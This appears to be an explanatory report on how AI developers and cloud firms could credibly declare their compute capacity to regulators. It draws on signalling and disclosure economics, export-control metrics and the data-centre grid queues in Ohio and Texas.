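# How firms can credibly disclose their compute capacity to regulators

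## Compute capacity and what regulators cannot see of it

Compute capacity is the amount of computation that a firm's AI chips could perform per unit of time, whether or not they are in use. Governments increasingly want this figure from the firms that develop large AI systems and the cloud companies that host them, and mostly depend on those firms to supply it. A firm's report of its own capacity to a regulator is called a declaration. Unlike the firm, the regulator usually does not know how many chips the firm has, where they are or what they do, so it has to decide how far to believe the declaration.

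A firm can easily support part of its declaration by letting an inspector into a building to count the chips. Showing that it has no other chips elsewhere is much harder, and this is the central difficulty in credible disclosure.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very many multiplications and additions at once, because training or running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to render images. Analysts use one GPU, Nvidia's H100, as a standard for comparison. Google designs its own kind of AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI chips" only for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes gaming cards and phone chips.

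A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. The chips can be far apart, but operators usually keep them together because communication over long distances is inefficient. A data centre is a building that houses clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Developers use the chips to run research experiments, train models and run finished models for users (inference).

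A firm's "compute" can mean four different quantities. The first is the chips it owns. The second is the chips it controls, which includes those it rents from others and excludes those it rents out. Both of these describe capacity. The third is the computation the chips actually performed over a month or a year, which differs from capacity because chips stand idle or run below their peak. The fourth is the computation that went into one training run, which is only a part of the third, and often a small part.

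The amount of compute a developer owns can differ greatly from the amount it uses, and from the amount that goes into its training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Google owns an enormous fleet but divides it between Google DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Ranking developers by the hardware they own would therefore put OpenAI near the bottom, although Epoch AI's median estimate is that it was using more computing power at the end of 2025 than any of the other four developers covered. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about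 evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024 most of the research and development share went to experiments and not to final training runs.

### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A FLOP count is the number of operations performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which chips can perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Legal thresholds for AI models are set in FLOP, while compute capacity is measured in FLOP/s. Some texts write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

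US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which the US export-control agency revised its limits on AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each a multiplication followed by an addition. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts these as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each input. A chip reaches the rule's main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Chips generally run faster on numbers with fewer bits, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the advantage of quoting the faster rate.

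Analysts outside government tend to measure compute capacity in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses only peak arithmetic rates and ignores other differences between chips, such as memory.

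### One fleet, several true figures

Take a firm with 100,000 H100s, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Its capacity is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

No real workload keeps chips at their peak, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Suppose that utilisation, the share of the peak that the firm actually achieves, is 40 percent, and that a training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run then uses

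10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training thresholds in laws and proposals are commonly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. This run exceeds the lower threshold about thirtyfold and the higher one threefold. The firm would pass 10²⁵ on the third day and 10²⁶ after about four weeks. The fleet is also unexceptional, since it makes up less than one percent of a world stock that had already exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

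The round figure of 10¹⁵ depends on the number format and on whether the chip skips certain entries that are zero, a shortcut called "sparsity". NVIDIA lists the main version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit formats, both with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, part of the documentation for its computing cluster, explains that these figures assume sparsity and halve without it. A firm could therefore report several capacity figures for the same 100,000 chips.

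| Counting rule | Declared figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 16-bit, no sparsity, at 40 percent utilisation | 0.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 16-bit, no sparsity, owned chips only (if the firm rents 80,000 of the 100,000) | 0.2 × 10²⁰ |

The largest figure is twenty times the smallest, and the firm could support each one with a datasheet, an operating log or a contract. Even the chip's name is somewhat ambiguous, since the version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot reaches only about three quarters of the main version's computing rate.

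The definition of TPP specifies how to treat different number formats. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only operations without sparsity, takes the highest performance that the manufacturer claims and, where bit lengths give different results, uses the highest. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800 at either its 16-bit or its 8-bit rate. A regulator could use the same conventions for declarations. Utilisation belongs only in figures for computation performed, because capacity measures what chips could do.

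Rented chips need their own reporting rule. If only owners report, a cloud company will list the 80,000 chips, but the regulator may never learn who uses them. If owners and users both report, the same chips will be counted twice unless someone can match the two lists. The cleanest arrangement is probably for each firm to state separately what it owns, rents out and rents in. The capacity it controls is then the first figure minus the second plus the third. If annual declarations cover only the chips a firm controls on the declaration date, a firm could rent the whole fleet for 90 days between two declarations and complete the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither declaration would show the rental.

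A firm might keep chips out of its reported capacity by placing them with a subsidiary or partner. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a similar problem by treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they cannot divide a project among themselves to stay below a threshold. The same definition would make sense for capacity.

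The amount of computation used in a training run is no more certain than a firm's capacity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, while the European Union's AI Act also includes activities such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a warning. Its developer reported direct development costs of under 6 million dollars, excluding the training of a stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including discarded attempts, and to submit itemised reports that an auditor can check. The Frontier Model Forum,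 an industry body, had recommended leaving out discarded branches.

### What outsiders can learn

Much information about compute capacity is public. Firms announce data centres and supply deals, builders often need permits that state the size of a site or its power connection, and listed companies publish accounts that show spending on equipment. OpenAI has gone further than its rivals by disclosing its capacity, measured in electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

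Power is an imprecise guide to computing capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is higher, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), presumably because newer chips do more operations per watt. The result depends on the mix of chips, which OpenAI has not published. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so scaling up an old estimate in proportion to power would have given too low a figure.

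Other firms' capacity is harder to estimate. For Google DeepMind, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and most of that width reflects uncertainty about how Google allocates its chips, not how many it has. Developers rarely disclose the exact chips available to them. They keep the terms of rental contracts confidential, and usually also how they divide capacity between customers and their own research. Expansion plans become public only in outline. OpenAI, for example, has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but a regulator cannot tell from that figure which chips will arrive, when, or at which sites.

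### Why regulators want the figure

The most direct reason for a regulator to know a firm's compute capacity is to apply training thresholds. The regulator can work out how soon the firm could cross a given threshold, as in the example above, and ask questions before the run is over. It can also identify firms that could not cross the threshold in any reasonable time and leave them alone.

Export control requires counts of physical chips and their locations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for instance, caps a chip's shipments to China and Macau under its new licensing route at half of its shipments to US customers, and the agency cannot apply this cap without unit figures. Rental complicates export control because a customer abroad can use a chip that never leaves the United States.

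Electricity planners need to know how much power a site will draw and when, rather than its FLOP or ownership. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million average American homes, and a grid operator that learns of such a load late has few good options.

Finally, capacity figures help governments anticipate what firms will be able to build. Sastry and colleagues propose using public information on compute to estimate different actors' current and future AI capabilities. The chips available for research and training matter most here, but how a firm divides its chips between these and other uses is among the hardest figures for outsiders to obtain. Each of the four purposes requires a somewhat different number, and a regulator that asks for "capacity" without defining it may receive a figure that suits another agency's purpose.

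### How good a proxy is it?

Safety regulators use compute capacity as a proxy for what a firm's models can do and the harm they might cause. Critics doubt that compute is a good proxy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who holds that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted.

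Compute capacity is an imperfect guide to what a firm's models can do. Better algorithms deliver the same performance from less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, so after a year an unchanged fleet of chips could do as much as a fleet about 2.5 times its size could before. Developers can also substitute inference for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that if a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to reach a capability, a system that samples many answers or reasons at greater length may need only 10²⁴. It also finds that no existing threshold regime places obligations on inference. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, gives comparable abilities for much less computation, and fine-tuning typically takes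 less than one percent of the computation used in pre-training. Some specialised models are also dangerous despite being small.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates thresholds for pausing AI development, calls compute a pragmatic though indirect proxy. It argues that the alternative, testing models for dangerous capabilities, misses failures that nobody has thought to test for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, whereas capabilities appear only afterwards. It would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, not to reach a final judgment on them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept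 them only together with measures closer to the actual risk.

Most of this dispute concerns training compute, and not all of the criticisms apply to capacity. The point about inference, if anything, favours capacity figures. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any compute measure of performance should include inference, and a count of chips does so automatically, because a chip adds the same amount to capacity whether it trains a model or serves one. Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem, since it changes what a given fleet can achieve without changing the declared figure. Capacity figures also do not reveal small but dangerous models. Regulators therefore have good reason to look more closely at a firm that declares a large capacity, but a small declared capacity is weak evidence that a firm's models are harmless.

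## Statements, costly signals and evidence

Suppose a firm declares that it controls 50,000 AI chips. A regulator might believe the figure because the firm has nothing to gain from lying, because it has done something that would have been too expensive for a liar, or because it has shown hardware or records that it could not have faked. Economists study these cases as cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable evidence. How useful each is to a regulator depends largely on whether the firm wants to appear to have more compute than it does, or less.

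### Which way firms want to mislead

Firms have an incentive to understate their compute when their legal duties grow with size. If a law imposes security and testing obligations on firms with more than 100,000 chips, a firm with 120,000 saves money by declaring 90,000. It may be able to do this without making a false statement, by leaving out a rented cluster.

Developers have an incentive to overstate how much power they need. Power is scarce, so requesting grid connections early, in several places at once and for more than they need improves their chance of getting enough somewhere. Larger announced projects also tend to attract more subsidies and investor attention. Oracle representatives have spoken of 1,000 long-term jobs at a large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, which has a tax abatement. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports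 that the Texas Tribune put the staff needed to run the site at about 100.

Under export controls, a firm may have no reason to misstate its total number of chips. If it has sent chips to a forbidden customer, it will want to declare the correct total but give a false location for those chips, or name a permitted subsidiary as their user.

One firm may face all of these incentives. A cloud company could ask a utility for a gigawatt of power, tell a safety regulator that it falls below the threshold, and tell the export agency that all its chips are in Virginia. Comparing these declarations would give agencies a useful check, although a discrepancy can be innocent because the utility's figure covers future load and the safety regulator's covers present chips.

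Texas is a mild example of firms treating different audiences differently. Developers have asked for enormous amounts of power, but some data centres did not answer a state survey of their water and power use, and the governor ordered an audit. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, got confidential answers from 95 percent of the projects in that audit. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but by early December 2026 only six projects had shown they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT attributed the reluctance partly to concern about revealing exact locations. The developers need not have lied, but they were more forthcoming about the power they wanted than about the resources they would use.

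### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled it with a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the number lies.

In a simple version of the model, a firm's capacity is equally likely to be anything from zero to one million chips, and the firm wants the regulator's best estimate to be 100,000 below the truth. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, every firm would subtract 100,000 from the number it reports. The regulator would learn to add it back, firms would subtract more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

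Two rough statements can survive, "below 700,000" and "above 700,000". After the first the regulator estimates 350,000, the middle of the range, and after the second 850,000. A firm with exactly 700,000 chips would like an estimate of 600,000, which is 250,000 away from both, so it does not care which statement it makes. Every smaller firm does better with the first statement and every larger firm with the second, and so nobody has a reason to lie. If the firm wants the estimate to be *s* chips too low, the dividing line comes out at

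500,000 + 2*s*.

The line moves up as *s* grows, and reaches the top of the range when *s* is 250,000. Every firm then makes the same statement, so the regulator learns nothing. With a smaller *s* of 50,000, three ranges are possible instead of two. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that talk conveys more information when the parties' preferences are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the extremes, where a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything and a sender with directly opposed interests can convey no information.

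In the example, "below 700,000" covers a much wider range than "above 700,000", so where firms want to look small, the regulator learns least from the firms that claim to be small. This imprecision also hurts firms. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they could choose before the sender learned its number.

Some statements about capacity are credible even when nobody checks them. A data-centre operator and its utility both want to avoid overloading a substation, so the operator's forecast of next week's load is probably honest. Its forecast for 2035 is less credible, because its place in the queue for a grid connection may depend on that forecast.

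A formal declaration is usually somewhat more credible than cheap talk, because audits and fines can make a false one expensive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying at no cost and being completely unable to lie as two ends of a continuum, and most legal declarations fall between them.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that would cost the firm more if its claim were false. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling*, in which Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they cannot observe ability before hiring. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education adds nothing to output, but a level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

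The less productive workers stay away from education if 2 − *y\** < 1, and the more productive ones acquire it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < *y\** < 2.

For any *y\** in this range, the difference in cost leads the two groups to choose different levels of education, so the employer can tell them apart by education alone. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

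A deposit for a grid connection can have the same effect. Suppose that a committed applicant has a 90 percent chance of building its data centre and a speculative applicant has a 10 percent chance. Each pays a deposit *d*, which it gets back if it builds and loses otherwise. The committed applicant's expected loss is 0.1*d* and the speculative applicant's is 0.9*d*. Let a place in the queue be worth *V* to either of them. The committed applicant applies if *V* > 0.1*d*, and the speculative one stays away if *V* < 0.9*d*, so only the first applies when

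*V*/0.9 < *d* < 10*V*.

For a place worth 10 million dollars, the deposit must be between about 11 million and 100 million dollars for honest firms to enter and dishonest ones to stay out. Dishonest firms would also enter if the deposit were smaller, and even honest firms would stay out if it were larger.

The place may be worth more to the speculator, who might hope to sell it. Writing *V*ₛ for its value to the speculative applicant and *V*꜀ for its value to the committed one, the condition becomes

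*V*ₛ/0.9 < *d* < *V*꜀/0.1.

Such a deposit exists only if *V*ₛ is less than nine times *V*꜀. The margin is wide here because the speculator is more likely to lose the money, but it disappears when the speculator, whose claim is false, has far more to gain from being believed.

Within the workable range, a utility does best to stay near the bottom. Spence points out that raising *y\** hurts only the more productive workers, since the others buy no education anyway. They may even end up worse off than if nobody had signalled at all. In the same way, an excessive deposit falls on the developers who really intend to build. (Strictly, economists speak of "screening" when the uninformed side sets the terms, as a utility does, and of "signalling" when the informed side moves first; Kurlat and Scheuer note that the choice of word traditionally rests on this alone.)

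In Spence's model, employers also learn how productive each worker is some time after hiring, and they correct their beliefs if education proved a poor guide. A utility can similarly see whether the data centre gets built.

### The electricity queues in Ohio and Texas

AEP Ohio, the largest utility in its state, has tried something close to the deposit model. In the summer of 2025, 50 prospective data-centre customers were asking it for 30 gigawatts, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). The combined demand of its existing customers had peaked at between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts in recent years. The utility had stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, and in July 2025 the state's utilities commission ordered it to lift the moratorium and introduce a special tariff for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

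The tariff applies to data centres above 25 megawatts, enough for about 18,000 H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. Applicants first had to pay for an engineering study, and AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, told the regional grid operator that the fee was non-refundable. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that requests for 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites remained after that step. The utility then offered twelve-year contracts with an exit charge equal to three years of payments. Customers without very strong credit also had to post collateral equal to half of the minimum charges. Developers signed for 5,642 megawatts. Each of the two steps cut the remaining demand by about 57 percent.

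The study fee could separate committed from speculative applicants, even though both paid the same amount, if a place in the queue pays off only for those who build. If a completed project is worth *G*, the committed applicant expects to gain 0.9*G* and the speculative one 0.1*G*, so any fee between those amounts discourages only the speculative applicant.

The minimum charges also discourage developers from exaggerating the size of a real project. Under the new tariff, a data centre pays for up to 85 percent of its contracted capacity, whether or not it uses it, compared with 65 percent before, according to the law firm Vorys. A developer that needs 500 megawatts and contracts for 1,000 therefore pays for 850. It can still overstate its need by about 18 percent, to 588 megawatts, without paying for unused capacity, because 85 percent of 588 is 500. Under the old rule, it could overstate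 its need by 54 percent.

The drop from 30 gigawatts to 5.6 overstates what the tariff achieved, so it supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects that the utility never used the 30-gigawatt figure as a planning forecast and only quoted it to the press (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). The objection has some merit, since AEP put the raw requests in Ohio at roughly 35 gigawatts in a forecast note but counted only customers who controlled land and were ready to sign. Developers had also signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, so some of the best-prepared projects had probably left the queue already.

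A refusal to sign also does not prove that a project was speculative, since a developer with a site and financing may have disliked a twelve-year commitment and gone to another state. Large technology companies had lobbied for shorter contracts, which fits Spence's point that senders bear the cost of a signal. The better test will come around 2030, by which time the utility expects the 5,642 megawatts to be in service.

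The manufacturers also accuse the utility itself of exaggerating. According to a summary by Energy Central, they say its later forecast of 13 gigawatts was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high and raised what consumers pay to secure future power supply. Whether or not they are right, a regulator that gets capacity figures through an intermediary has to consider the intermediary's interests too.

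POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that the state's queue for large grid connections had reached 474 gigawatts by July 2026, about 90 percent of it for data centres, while the grid's record peak was 91 gigawatts. The data-centre share would run about 300 million H100s, about twenty times the world stock that Epoch AI had counted earlier in the year. The comparison is rough because the requests were for future years, and most of the projects were not expected to be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Kern reports that the six buildings finished by September 2026 at the Abilene campus total 618 megawatts on Epoch AI's estimate.

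Texas responded with a 2025 law that requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show that they control a site and make financial commitments before ERCOT studies their projects. To enter the first group of studies, called Batch Zero, most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT's preliminary count in September included 362 projects totalling 191.8 gigawatts in the group and 373 projects totalling more than 300 gigawatts outside it.

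The security cannot explain all of this reduction, because ERCOT had also planned to sort projects by their maturity, including completed studies and equipment purchases. The remaining projects still totaled twice the state's record demand. One reason may be that the security is too small to discourage a developer who hopes to profit from a scarce connection. Under the deposit formula, if a developer that never builds loses the whole security, 50,000 dollars per megawatt deters a speculator only when the place is worth less than 45,000 dollars per megawatt. In Ohio, by comparison, the developer SB Energy has committed to paying 4.2 billion dollars for the transmission lines to a planned 10-gigawatt campus, according to AEP Ohio (2026). That is 420,000 dollars per megawatt for the lines alone, about eight times the security.

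ERCOT therefore also checks developers' claims. It asks for leases, deeds and permits, and has said it will remove any project whose supporting statement was materially false, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Kern describes the wider state audit, with reports due in December 2026, as an attempt to sort real projects from hypothetical ones.

### Why spending money does not prove that a firm is small

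Regulators in Ohio and Texas wanted to catch firms that overstated their power needs, and they could make overstatement expensive by asking anyone who claimed to need a lot of power for money. A safety regulator usually worries that firms will understate their compute capacity, and the same method does not work for that.

Requiring a payment as proof of good faith can favor dishonest firms, because the firm with the most to hide is the most willing to pay. Suppose two firms each declare 50,000 chips, but one of them has 500,000. Strict oversight costs a firm 100 dollars a year for each chip it really has, and a firm escapes it by convincing the regulator that it is small. Being believed is therefore worth 5 million dollars a year to the honest firm and 50 million to the dishonest one. If the regulator asks for 4 million dollars, both firms pay, but if it asks for 10 million, only the dishonest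 firm does.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty in international politics. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so make them less likely to start a preventive war. An aggressive government would pay even more than a restrained one to be believed, since reassured rivals would leave it alone until it was strong enough to overpower them. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two apart by looking at money that a government spends regardless of what it does later.

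Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, following earlier work on international relations. The last column gives examples for a firm that claims to be small.

| Kind of cost | When it falls due | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A large one-off registration fee |
| Instalment | Later | No | A yearly fee |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the firm pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
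| Reducible | Now | Yes, the firm recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Money held in escrow |

A deposit for a grid connection is a reducible cost. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, although they doubt that anyone could make the sums large enough in the case they study. Reputation may matter more for AI firms than for the job seekers in Spence's model. Spence chose job seekers partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting, whereas a large AI firm will deal with the same regulator year after year.

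Escrow and reputation work only if someone discovers the broken promise. A utility would almost certainly notice that a promised data centre had not been built, but a regulator may never learn of one built in secret. If the regulator has a 5 percent chance of finding the hidden 450,000 chips, the dishonest firm in the example would put up a bond of almost a billion dollars to save 50 million. Spence's employers could correct a mistaken belief once they saw a worker's output. A regulator that trusts a false declaration and never finds the hidden chips has no such opportunity, and it may become more confident with each uneventful year.

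Patell and Guest add that intentions can change after a signal, so a government that made a promise sincerely may later break it. Compute capacity can change even faster, because a firm can rent more chips soon after putting money in escrow.

Weak signals can still be useful. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure how much of a threat they face, because a modest change in their beliefs may be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, a small change in probabilities can help a regulator with few inspectors decide which firm to visit first, though the regulator should not treat a fee as proof.

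### Evidence that firms can show or withhold

Verifiable evidence is material that a firm can withhold but, by assumption, cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers by Grossman and Milgrom, both from 1981. The firm's motives matter much less here than they do for cheap talk. A regulator can accept a genuine delivery record even from a firm that is willing to lie, because the firm could not have produced the record without the delivery. The unravelling argument addresses what the regulator should conclude when a firm discloses nothing.

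Evidence works well against overstatement. A developer that claims to be ready to build can show a deed and permits, and a firm that claims to have 500,000 chips can let somebody count them. A firm with only 50,000 would fail that count. Evidence works almost as well for claims about location if each chip has a reliable identity, since a chip that an inspector finds in Virginia cannot be in another country at the same time.

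Understating capacity is harder to expose than overstating it. A firm that hides some of its 500,000 chips can pass the same inspection as an honest firm, with equally genuine records, if it chooses which building to open. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem for promises about AI systems. Rivals would have to believe both that the systems they know of are harmless and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think a government might have to track large amounts of compute across the whole country to support the second claim, because it would need to rule out secret data centres.

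The policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the general case for better evidence in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the 2024 US election. He wants AI developers and governments to be able to show outsiders that they pose no significant danger to others. He expects that without such proof each side will cut corners on safety for fear that its competitors are doing so. Although he speaks of signals, most of what he proposes is evidence in the economists' sense, such as audits by neutral third parties who confirm a claim without publishing the underlying data.

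Brundage admits that the information needed to reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets or weaken security. Mandatory reporting would somewhat ease the concern about trade secrets, because no firm would have to take the commercial risk of disclosing alone. Firms may also be able to forge evidence that is assumed to be unforgeable. Brundage mentions Volkswagen, whose cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised when a test was under way.

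He still thinks the problem is tractable, partly because AI depends on physical inputs that governments can track. He is somewhat encouraged by arms control, where rival states have accepted inspections of nuclear weapon facilities and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories while protecting their commercial secrets. He would start with pilot projects modelled on an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He would also pay whistleblowers who report false claims, for example by revealing a secret data centre built with black-market chips.

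Brundage puts control of compute before many other measures. He argues that even if a laboratory opens one project to inspectors and fully satisfies them, others will still suspect it as long as it could be running a second project on chips that nobody else knows about.

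## Will firms reveal their capacity unprompted?

According to a well-known argument in economics, a regulator may not need to demand capacity figures. If firms hold verifiable evidence of their capacity, the regulator can assume that a silent firm has bad news, so every firm with better news will want to disclose it. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), writing about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, arrived at the argument independently. It is fairly convincing for firms that want to look large, but it fails for firms that want to look small, which are usually the ones that worry a safety regulator.

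### How silence unravels

Suppose a ministry allocates subsidised electricity among AI firms, giving more to those it believes have more chips. Three firms apply, with 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 chips. The ministry knows these three numbers but not which firm has which. Any of the firms can let officials into its data centres to count the chips.

If all three firms stay silent, the ministry's best estimate for each is the average, 60,000 chips. That underestimate hurts the largest firm, which has 100,000, so it allows an inspection. A silent firm must now have either 20,000 or 60,000 chips, so the ministry lowers its estimate to 40,000. This underestimates the middle firm, which then allows an inspection too. Only the smallest firm stays silent, and the ministry can infer without inspecting it that it has 20,000 chips.

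The argument does not depend on the number of firms. A firm that can prove its size never has to accept an estimate below it, so the ministry underestimates no firm. If the ministry reasons correctly, its estimates are also right on average, so none can be too high either. Bertomeu shows that unravelling is equivalent to the collapse of a used-car market, where the owners of the best cars withdraw first and the average quality of the rest keeps falling.

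Milgrom wrote mainly about a salesman and a buyer, although he also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. His salesman can conceal data or describe it vaguely but cannot misstate it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and gives every vague claim its least favourable reading. A firm that proves only that it has "at least 50,000 chips" would get credit for exactly 50,000, so it gains nothing by being vague. The ministry could also ignore all evidence, and firms would then not bother to provide any. Milgrom rules this out because a ministry that had just counted a firm's chips would act against its own interest by ignoring the result.

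Officials may not have time to count everything. In a variant of the model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a firm has ten sites and the ministry can visit three. The firm shows its three largest, which hold 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips. The ministry can conclude the other seven hold at most 20,000 each, which puts the total between 90,000 and 230,000 chips.

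The theory predicts that the largest firm will disclose its capacity first and that the next largest will then follow. AI developers seem to have taken only the first step. OpenAI, which probably uses more compute than its main rivals, has published its capacity in gigawatts, but its rivals have disclosed less.

Unravelling requires several conditions to hold at once. The regulator must know that the firm has evidence, and disclosure must cost nothing. The regulator must also interpret silence correctly and respond to every change in its estimate of the firm's capacity. The firm must want all its audiences to think its capacity is large, and its evidence must be able to rule out every less favourable possibility.

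### Firms that have nothing to show

If some firms have no evidence of their capacity, a ministry cannot be sure why a firm is silent. Dye (1985) studied this situation, in which only some sellers are informed and outsiders cannot tell which ones. An AI firm presumably knows roughly how much compute it controls, but it may be unable to prove it. For instance, a firm that rents through a reseller may have a contract for computing hours but no list of machines.

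Let capacity be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100,000 chips, and let *p* be the probability that a firm has no evidence. These firms stay silent because they have no choice. Firms that have evidence but whose capacity is below some level *x* stay silent to hide among them. The silent firms then consist of a share *p* with an average capacity of 1/2 and a share (1 − *p*)*x* with an average of *x*/2. A firm exactly at the dividing line must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so the ministry's estimate for silent firms has to equal *x*:

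[*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* × *x*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*] = *x*

The solution is

*x* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of firms have no evidence, *x* is one third, or about 33,300 chips. Half of the silent firms then have no evidence and average 50,000 chips, while the other half are withholding evidence and average about 16,700. The ministry estimates 33,300 chips for each silent firm, which matches the group's average but is too high or too low for nearly every firm in it.

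A few firms without evidence can allow many others to stay silent. If only one firm in a hundred has no evidence, every firm with fewer than about 9,100 chips still stays silent, which is roughly nine percent of those that could disclose. Even so, a rule requiring firms to keep proper inventories would lead most of the silent firms to disclose by reducing *p* from 25 percent to 1 percent. Disclosure would remain voluntary.

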